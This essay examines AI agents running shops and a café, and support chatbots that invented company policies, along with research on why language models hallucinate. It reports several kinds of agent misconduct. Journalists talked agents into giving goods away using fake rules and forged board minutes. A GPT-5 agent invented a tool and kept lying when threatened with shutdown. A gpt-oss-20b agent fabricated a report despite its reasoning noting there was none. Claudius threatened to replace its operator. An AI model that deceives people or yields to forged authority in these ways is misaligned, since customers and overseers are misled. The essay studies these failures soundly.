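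In Backlund's account of the approvals, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would hold the same view. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A second check is useful only if it catches errors the first misses, and a story that persuades one copy of a model is likely to persuade another, even one told to be strict.

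Cash also seems to have relied on Claudius for the facts of each case, and Claudius was already arguing for the customer. The purchase cost in the inventory system is a better check because the customer's story can't change it.

A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which left Claudius free to sell food and drinks. By mid-2026, with a newer Sonnet model, Cash and Claudius had also divided their work. Cash ran new projects, while Claudius handled daily requests and was less likely to quote prices that were too low. They still sometimes failed to coordinate. Cash once told Claudius not to buy something, but Claudius had already started checking out and did not see the message until it was too late.

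When nobody interrupted them, the two agents sometimes talked all night. Staff arrived in the morning to find long exchanges in capital letters about "eternal transcendence". In the exchange that Anthropic published, the agents were celebrating $527 and an "infinite pipeline" after almost 13 hours. Petersson hypothesizes that the context window filled with the agents' own talk instead of outside information, and that the models then drifted back to behavior learned in training. With no customers or deliveries to deal with, the agents were mainly replying to each other's praise.

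An agent can also escalate on its own. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a manager agent that was waiting for human staff to process refunds. After about half an hour without a reply, its written reasoning described a "nuclear payment" apocalypse, and it was creating notes and tasks with almost no content. More forceful prompting eventually stopped Seymour Cash's all-night conversations.

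The onion contract was a more ordinary business mistake. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash responded enthusiastically, found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed $0.65 for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between that price and the January price. If onions had reached $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140 without selling anything.

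Neither agent objected. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. The agents had researched the price, as the new procedure required, but the procedure had no step for checking legality. Cash, as a second reviewer, could have caught the problem but also missed it.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let Claudius run a machine in its newsroom for three weeks. To Vima carries an account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine. The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept firmly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Stern then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

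One journalist, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another cited a fake company rule, telling Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. It told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for the money.

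After a week Anthropic installed the second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included another agent, Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then produced forged documents, including notes of a board meeting at which the directors had supposedly suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius relayed them to Cash, who accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

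Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. But a longer history also meant that more people had tried to trick it, more times, and the newsroom trial can't separate these causes. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models available to the public.

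### Inventions that grew under questioning

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with six different models and more than 500 users. In its safety report, Andon Labs wrote that the agents sometimes gave customers false information, such as about the status of an order. Usually the correct information had left the context window, or the agent had not used a tool to check. The agent usually apologized when someone corrected it, but in a few cases its behaviour looked more like deliberate deception.

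In one of them, Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was operating Amazon's website. It described a script that logged into the company's account, filled the cart and stopped before the final click. It had no such tool. When Backlund asked for more, it added technical details. When he said he did not think the tool existed, the agent replied that the script ran on a separate server and so did not appear in the list of tools. He then asked for the tool's name and inputs, and the agent supplied a name, five inputs, a list of outputs and a sample command. Even when he threatened to shut it down for lying, it never admitted that it had made the tool up, but offered to stop using it.

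This kind of detail is weak evidence that a language model knows what it is talking about, though people often treat it as a sign of knowledge. The model's training text includes many real scripts, so it can easily describe one that doesn't exist. Asking the GPT-5 agent for more detail led it to invent more. Checking the list of tools or the trace would have settled the matter.

In another case, Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who on its team made sure prices were fair. The agent described a four-person pricing team that did not exist. When he asked for the members' names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones, then settled on four generic ones, starting with Alex Martinez.

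The same model also told Petersson that a PDF of a safety inspection report was in his inbox, though no such report existed. It had written in its reasoning that it had no file and no way to send email, and continued, "But we can say we did." It also gave him a made-up link and a summary that found no fire hazards.

As published, all three conversations begin with a question that falsely assumes that the agent is operating Amazon, that it has a team, or that there is a document to find. The agents should have rejected the assumption, but they accepted it and made up whatever the question called for. Andon Labs sees the same pattern of agents fabricating things to please a customer in practically all its examples of deception.

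All these statements are hallucinations, but they are deceptive only if the agent had access to the truth and tried to make someone believe otherwise. The evidence of deception is strongest for gpt-oss-20b, which wrote in its reasoning that the names and the document were missing. The same reasoning shows repeated attempts to find an answer that would satisfy the request, but no larger scheme.

The GPT-5 case is harder to judge because Andon Labs published the agent's messages without its reasoning. The agent should have been able to see from its prompt that this tool was missing, especially after a direct challenge. But its earlier answers were also in the context window, and they may have made a similar answer more likely.

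Claudius's claims about Sarah and the blazer look least like deception. It tried to contact security about the confusion, and it recorded the imaginary meeting in its own notes, where there was no customer to mislead.

As with the false soda price in Vending-Bench 2, the remedy depends on the cause. Requiring a lookup helps when an agent hasn't checked, but the agent with the missing inspection report already knew there was no file, so a second search would not have helped. A better safeguard in that case is software that tests links before a message is sent, or training that makes "there is no such document" an acceptable answer.

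### Helpfulness, tools and dishonest customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs trace much of this behaviour to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant grants a customer's request for a discount, whereas a shopkeeper has reason to refuse. Petersson had hoped the agent would act like an entrepreneur and stock an item once five other people had asked for it, but it acted like an assistant and fetched whatever anyone requested.

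This explanation fits the discounts and giveaways well. It also fits an extreme case in the safety report, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped counter such requests, which suggests that a stronger tendency was overriding the goal. Claudius could also refuse requests when its training had prepared it to. It turned down requests for methamphetamine and other harmful items from the same employees who talked it into discounts.

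However, nobody ran the shop with a comparable model that lacked this training, and Anthropic calls the idea speculation. The idea also does not explain some of the errors. Ordering the Irn-Bru would have pleased the customer and made a profit, but Claudius did not order it. Nor does a wish to please explain why Claudius threatened to replace Andon Labs over a person who did not exist.

Missing tools better explain the losses on sales to honest customers. Once Claudius could see its costs and had to research a price before quoting it, it dealt reliably with customers acting in good faith. Anthropic reports that Claudius remained vulnerable to customers acting in bad faith, and the newsroom trial supports this.

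In *Project Vend*, a short comment on the first phase, the software developer Willison recalls wondering at once whether Anthropic's staff would trick the machine. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day to trick the agent at each of its locations, and it accepts that this made the tests less realistic. An ordinary office shop would probably lose less. But Claudius invented a payment account without being tricked, and a company that opens an agent to the public cannot count on every customer being honest. In the newsroom, one determined journalist twice got the agent to make everything free.

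Better software can stop some of these tricks without any change to the model. Andon Labs' agents used to see only a customer's display name on Slack, so some users copied an employee's profile and got an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Showing the agent a unique account identifier would have exposed the impostors. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase.

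## Luna and Mona: agents managing a store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses run by AI agents. Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. Unlike Claudius, both have employees. They have made mistakes that look like a lack of common sense, such as ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Most of what went wrong in the two businesses has a simpler explanation than language models not really knowing what their words mean. Mistakes like the egg order do suggest that they don't, but philosophers disagree about that.

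### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The shop sells candles, books, prints and games.

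The staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that there were three of them by late April. Luna paid the one man $24 an hour and the two women $22, and explained that he had more experience.

Customers pick up a telephone receiver and tell Luna what they want to buy. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes an SFGate reporter's attempt to buy an Olipop soda. Luna apologised that the shop did not sell lollipops. The reporter corrected it, and the sale went through.

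It is unclear how much of the shop Luna really runs. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. The post was a reply to someone who had asked for logs, which would have been better evidence. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back room because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

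Luna also seems harder to bargain with than Claudius was. One visitor told Axios that he had tried and failed to negotiate prices, including that of a $75 hoodie, and to find out the shop's margins. But a single visitor is a much weaker test than a newsroom full of journalists.

The shop has not made a profit. Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April the store had lost $13,000. By September Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. The SFGate reporter saw no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and found nothing useful to buy. Poor choice of stock may have cost the shop more than any of the mistakes reported in the news.

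### Luna's errors

An agent could make mistakes like these because it lacks general knowledge about the world, lacks a fact about this shop, has no memory of something it did earlier, or has the relevant fact but fails to use it.

When NBC News phoned Luna a few days before the opening, Luna praised the store's tea, but the store sold no tea, according to the summary of NBC's story in Financial Radars' *AI Agent Opens Store, Forgets to Schedule Staff*. Luna had chosen the stock itself, so a list of products must have existed. Either the list was outside the model's context window during the call, or it was inside and the model did not use it.

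Luna later wrote, "I struggle with fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". This explanation may be right, and it matches what Andon Labs saw in its office vending machines, but Luna may have invented it too. The trace of the call would be more reliable evidence. In a later interview with Sherwood News, Luna said tea was one of the better sellers, with a margin of 30% to 40%. The shop may have started stocking tea by then, and its sales records would show whether it had.

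Luna had hired two people but scheduled neither of them for opening day, according to SFist (2026), though Gadget Review's *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco* puts the lapse on the second day. Luna had recruited them to staff the store, and it had the opening date. Most likely it had every fact it needed, but nothing prompted it to put them together. A human manager would think ahead to the first morning and notice that nobody would be there to unlock the door, whereas an agent runs when a message or timer starts it and tends to deal with whatever that trigger was about.

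Luna also kept ordering candles, as SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports. It likely lost track of earlier orders, and Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* names the lack of long-term memory as a limit on such agents. But Luna may instead have reordered candles because it judged that they sold well. To attribute the repeated orders to forgetting, one would need to know whether the number of candles in stock was in Luna's context window each time it placed an order.

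Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and listed them for sale. It evidently had a record of the covers but no longer of why it had bought them. A stock list that gives quantities without purposes would lead to this error.

Luna also repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. The first request came from misreading a photo, but the later ones also suggest a memory problem, since a single note that the cover is part of the floor should have prevented them.

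In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. According to Stan, Luna gave the worker progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action on the contract. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

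The policy had left Luna's context window but was still in its external memory, where a search could find it. Luna didn't search, probably because nothing in the window indicated that there was a policy to look up. Always keeping a short index of existing rules in the context window would help more than enlarging the external memory.

Andon Labs' intervention does not prove, however, that forgetting caused the delay, because the company both sent Luna to find the policy and asked whether to keep the worker. The question alone might have been enough to prompt a decision, since 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is a bad record under any policy. Luna already knew about the lateness, having issued the warnings. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, takes the episode as a sign that agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. Training that favours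 leniency, which Anthropic suspected in Claudius's case, could also explain the delay.

### Andon Café

Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. According to The Express Tribune (2026), it advertised for staff on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people. The baristas make the coffee and receive Mona's instructions on Slack.

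Mona did much of the café's setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, designed a menu, opened wholesale accounts for bread and pastries, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. These tasks take many steps and involve organisations outside the experiment. They also come with forms and written requirements, which an agent can use to work out what to do next and check whether it has succeeded, while running a kitchen provides fewer such cues.

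By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its budget. Much of the spending went on one-off setup costs, so the autumn figures are a better guide to how the café trades. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café makes fewer than ten sales most days, and on many days the fees for running Mona's model match or exceed the day's revenue.

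### Mona's errors

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff told Mona that they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

The first of these two errors depends on a fact about this café. A person ordering supplies for an unfamiliar kitchen could make the same mistake, though a careful one would ask what equipment it had. The second involves the general knowledge that high-speed ovens usually heat food partly with microwaves, which can make whole eggs burst. Warnings about this are common on the internet, so Gemini would probably give the right answer if asked directly. If so, Mona failed to use information that the model could supply.

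Mona made a similar mistake with tomatoes. Fresh ones were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes keep longer, so the order solved the problem as Mona had framed it, but it ignored the unstated requirement that the tomatoes be suitable for a sandwich. The model was trained on many recipes, so it very likely had the information that canned tomatoes are soft and wet.

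Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk, and the baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The napkins would last 300 days at ten sales a day and two napkins a sale. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes such purchases to Mona's limited context window, saying that Mona "completely forgets" old orders once they drop out of it.

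Forgetting would explain why an agent buys gloves on Monday and again on Thursday, but not a single order for 3,000. That is more likely to come from a wrong estimate of how many customers the café would have, or from a wholesaler's pack sizes. The dates and quantities of the orders would show which happened. Forgetting also cannot explain the eggs, because the problem was that Mona ordered them at all.

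Even where forgetting is the cause, a larger context window may not be the best remedy, because agents with larger windows did worse in the vending simulation. A more direct remedy would be for the software to insert a current stock list before every order. This might also help with bread, since Mona sometimes ordered too much and sometimes ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. To prevent late orders, Mona would also need a reminder of the bakery's deadline.

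Mona once told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026). Mona does organise events, so it may have mistaken an enquiry for a booking, or it may have made the event up. The two errors need different remedies, and checking Mona's inbox would show which one occurred.

Mona had to apply to the police for an outdoor seating permit. Its first application included a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street outside the café, and the police sent the application back for revision. Mona could have asked a barista for a photo and some measurements. It also failed to take into account that it had no view of the street. The sketch resembles the invented inspection report in Andon Labs' office tests.

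The police officer who handled the sketch had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither had the suppliers who often get several emails headed "EMERGENCY" from Mona when it needs to correct an order. Willison considers this unethical and argues that a person should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects other people. Such a check would probably have caught the sketch, since anyone who worked at the café could have compared it with the view from the door.

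### How to test which gap caused an error

These diagnoses are guesses based on short descriptions. A company with access to the trace could test them by rerunning the model from just before the mistake with one thing changed.

| Possible gap | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Ask the bare question in a new conversation: "Can I cook whole eggs in a high-speed oven?" | The model usually answers wrongly |
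| A fact about the shop | Add the missing fact: "The café has no stove" | The egg order disappears |
| Memory of an earlier act | Add past orders and current stock | The repeat order disappears |
| Use of a known fact | Add a reminder with no new facts: "Check that the kitchen can prepare each item" | The error disappears, although the model had the fact all along |

Each version needs many runs because a model's output varies, so the error could disappear by chance. The last row is also a control for the two above it. Adding "the café has no stove" supplies a fact but also draws attention to the equipment. If the reminder alone works just as well, the model already had the fact or could have looked it up.

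The staff came close to running the second test when they told Mona that they could not cook the eggs. That ruled out the original plan, but Mona then proposed the oven, which revealed a second gap that the first had hidden. One error can have several causes, so a company should keep testing after a fix works once.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

A model might pass all of these tests and still not know what an egg is. One source of this worry is Harnad's dictionary, in which every unknown symbol leads only to other unknown symbols. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate form, the marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention usually concerns something outside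 language. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no way to learn this relation, because it receives only form.

In a thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the islanders. Small talk goes smoothly. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send back praise that seems to fit, because the islander reads meaning into it. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to build a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful answer.

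Today's models give sensible advice about bears, having been trained on far more text than the octopus overheard. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that text shows how words relate to one another, but that the same relations could fit different things, much as one equation can describe a swinging weight or an electrical circuit. Nothing in the equation determines which one it describes. A physicist decides that, and on the sceptic's view people do the same when they read a model's output. Better predictions would not change this, because they would still be predictions of form.

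Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that meaning is mainly a link to objects. The word "unicorn" has a meaning even though there are no unicorns, and many people talk sensibly about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart. They favour the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts in the same mind. On this view, grasping "stove" largely means knowing that stoves heat pans, that people normally boil eggs on them, and that a café without one needs a different menu.

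Those relations shape what people write, so a model trained to predict their writing may come to reproduce them internally. Whether it has done so depends on its internal states, and Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can settle the question just by pointing out that the training data was text. They claim only that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, which leaves room for others that models lack. A sceptic will respond that a web of roles with no link to the world has the same problem as Harnad's dictionary. The two sides then disagree about whether the web is already part of meaning or becomes meaningful only once something anchors it.

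Mollo and Millière accept that the anchor matters, but they argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model can have one without eyes or a body. They draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because carrying that information was useful. On this approach, a honeybee's dance is about nectar because it varies with the nectar's location and evolution preserved it for that reason.

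Text carries information about the world because people wrote much of it in response to the world. Developers then train models further on human judgements of their answers, and those judgements partly reward truth. Mollo and Millière argue that this can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. They think learning to predict text may do the same by itself in limited domains, and cite research on models' internal workings in support. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

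The weakest step in Mollo and Millière's argument is the move from human judgements to truth. Raters reward answers that they believe and like, so training might select internal states for pleasing the raters. The function of those states would then concern people's approval more than the world. Luna praised tea that it did not sell, which fits this suspicion. But this example does not refute Mollo and Millière, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does. On their account, a state must represent something before it can misrepresent that thing.

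### What the two businesses can show about meaning

Evidence from the two businesses cannot settle this dispute. Mona's successful permit application is compatible with every position, since Bender and Koller would expect a model trained on enough text to handle many familiar tasks. The agents' errors don't show that their words are meaningless, because people who know what eggs are also order the wrong supplies for kitchens they have never seen, forget their own policies and leave gaps in the staff rota.

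Neither agent is a clear example of a system that learned from text alone. The Claude and Gemini models accept images, and their developers trained them on human feedback. Bender and Koller limited their argument to training on form, and allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training paired language with other kinds of data. Luna has photographs of its shop but still mistook an electrical cover for a coaster. This agrees with Mollo and Millière's claim that a camera is not sufficient, though a single misread image is weak evidence.

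The oven suggestion is the closest to the failure the octopus story predicts, because it involves a physical object in an unfamiliar situation. But the octopus failed because nothing like the bear had appeared in its messages, whereas many texts mention exploding eggs. A better test would use physical problems that no text describes, such as whether an oddly shaped table fits through the café's door. Researchers could compare models trained with and without images, giving both every measurement in words. If the text-only models kept failing, that would suggest text lacks something needed for physical reasoning. It still would not prove that the models' words lacked meaning, because on Piantadosi and Hill's view they might have the concepts but reason poorly with them.

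The store and the café are more informative about the other senses of grounding. Mona either had no equipment list or did not check it before buying the eggs, and it drew the street without looking at a photo. Luna did not retrieve its own policy until someone told it to search. A company can supply the list, the photo and the reminder without deciding whether its agent understands the word "egg". Even if philosophers agreed that Gemini's words have meaning, Mona would still need someone to tell it that the café had no stove.

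## Customer support agents that invented company policy

Customer support agents spend much of their time answering questions about company rules, which the company usually has in writing and can give to the agent. Even so, support bots at two companies told customers about rules that did not exist. Air Canada's bot gave a false rule in an answer that linked to the real one. Cursor, a code editor, had no relevant rule because the customer had run into a bug.

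### Air Canada's refund rule

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked its chatbot about them. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

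The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought tickets there and back at full price, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

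Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

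Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. His figures contain two $10 addition errors, so the damages should have been $20 higher. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never submitted them, so Rivers could not assess that defence. A company that submitted a clear disclaimer might have a stronger defence.

Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model, since the company did not disclose how it worked. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots still chose from answers that staff had written in advance. If this one did too, a person probably wrote the false rule, perhaps when it was still true. The case shows who pays for a chatbot's false statement, but it does little to explain why language models make them.

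A German court later also held a company responsible for what its AI wrote. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich found Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

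The two rulings concern different kinds of harm. Moffatt lost money by relying on a false statement, while the publishers objected to false statements about themselves. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts, but lawyers abroad refer to it. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses it to introduce the question of whether a company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements.

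### Cursor's login rule

In April 2025 programmers noticed that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers. When one of them asked customer support why, an AI agent replied with a policy it had made up. According to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, its email was signed "Sam" and said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor was designed to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

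The story spread quickly among developers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company that makes Cursor, apologised on Reddit and wrote that customers could use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the company refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labelling AI responses in support emails. The logouts seem to have come from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, which the company has since fixed.

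The customer asked for a cause, and the agent gave one while the company was still investigating. The agent probably had no document that contained the real cause. Many software companies limit the number of devices per subscription, and such a limit would explain everything the customer had described. The agents in Vending-Bench made a similar mistake when they blamed a failed restock on a dishonest supplier.

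An invented explanation can also stop a company from learning about a fault. Truell described AI-assisted responses as "the first filter for email support". When customers read in such a response that a bug is intentional, they have less reason to report it again, and an engineer may never see the complaint.

### Why a trained model guesses

Sam could have replied that it did not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why models often answer anyway. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

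Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The result is a probability for every possible statement. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Suppose that someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. The model can sort them if everything above a certain probability counts as valid. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that:

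generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

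The link exists because a model that puts a false statement above the threshold gives it a substantial probability and will sometimes produce it. If the model instead puts true statements below the threshold, they still make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model has to give statements below the threshold that same total probability. Each true statement there can have only a tiny probability, so most of the total goes to false ones.

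If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess among 365 dates. One of them is right, so nearly every date it generates will be wrong.

Developers can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

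The 20% is approximate because the full theorem subtracts error terms that shrink as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

A small company's login rule may appear on only one website, whereas a large airline's refund rules may appear on many. A rule that changed last week will not be in the model's training text. But the model has learned from other companies' policies how such rules usually read, so it can invent a convincing one.

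These results apply to pretrained models, which developers then train further. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know". Invented policies are therefore not inevitable in a finished product.

### Tests that reward guessing

Further training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests counteract this effect. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

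Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should say that it doesn't know. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

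A company can use the same calculation to decide when its agent should pass a question to staff. If a right answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45, the agent should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be right, because the loss is nine times the gain. If a wrong answer costs as much as Moffatt's damages, the threshold rises above 99%. Most wrong answers cost far less, but a company can set a higher threshold for questions about refunds than for questions about opening hours.

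In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, it gave no answer. These percentages follow from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding:

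| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also reduced the share of right answers for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The scoring method also affects which model looks best. Grok 4 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on accuracy, but Claude scored slightly higher when the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

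When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of one point, it raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. This suggests that a company can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" to stop its agent from guessing.

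### Objections to this account

How a developer trains a model can greatly affect how often it guesses, even if some tendency to hallucinate is built in. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro only 1%, although both presumably use the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination results from this design, that incentives only affect how it appears, and that eliminating it requires adding something to the architecture.

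*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model may invent an answer because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for not admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues name both causes, but neither their analysis nor their test of the safeguard separates them empirically. The test shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not that changing the scores would lead developers to produce more honest models.

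Human ratings can reward guessing, as benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate models' answers for training often prefer confident ones. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they also prefer answers that agree with them. A company could create the same problem by judging its support agent on customer satisfaction, since a customer may rate a clear but false answer above an honest "I don't know".

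*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. This is less of a problem for a support desk, because the agent can pass difficult questions to a person.

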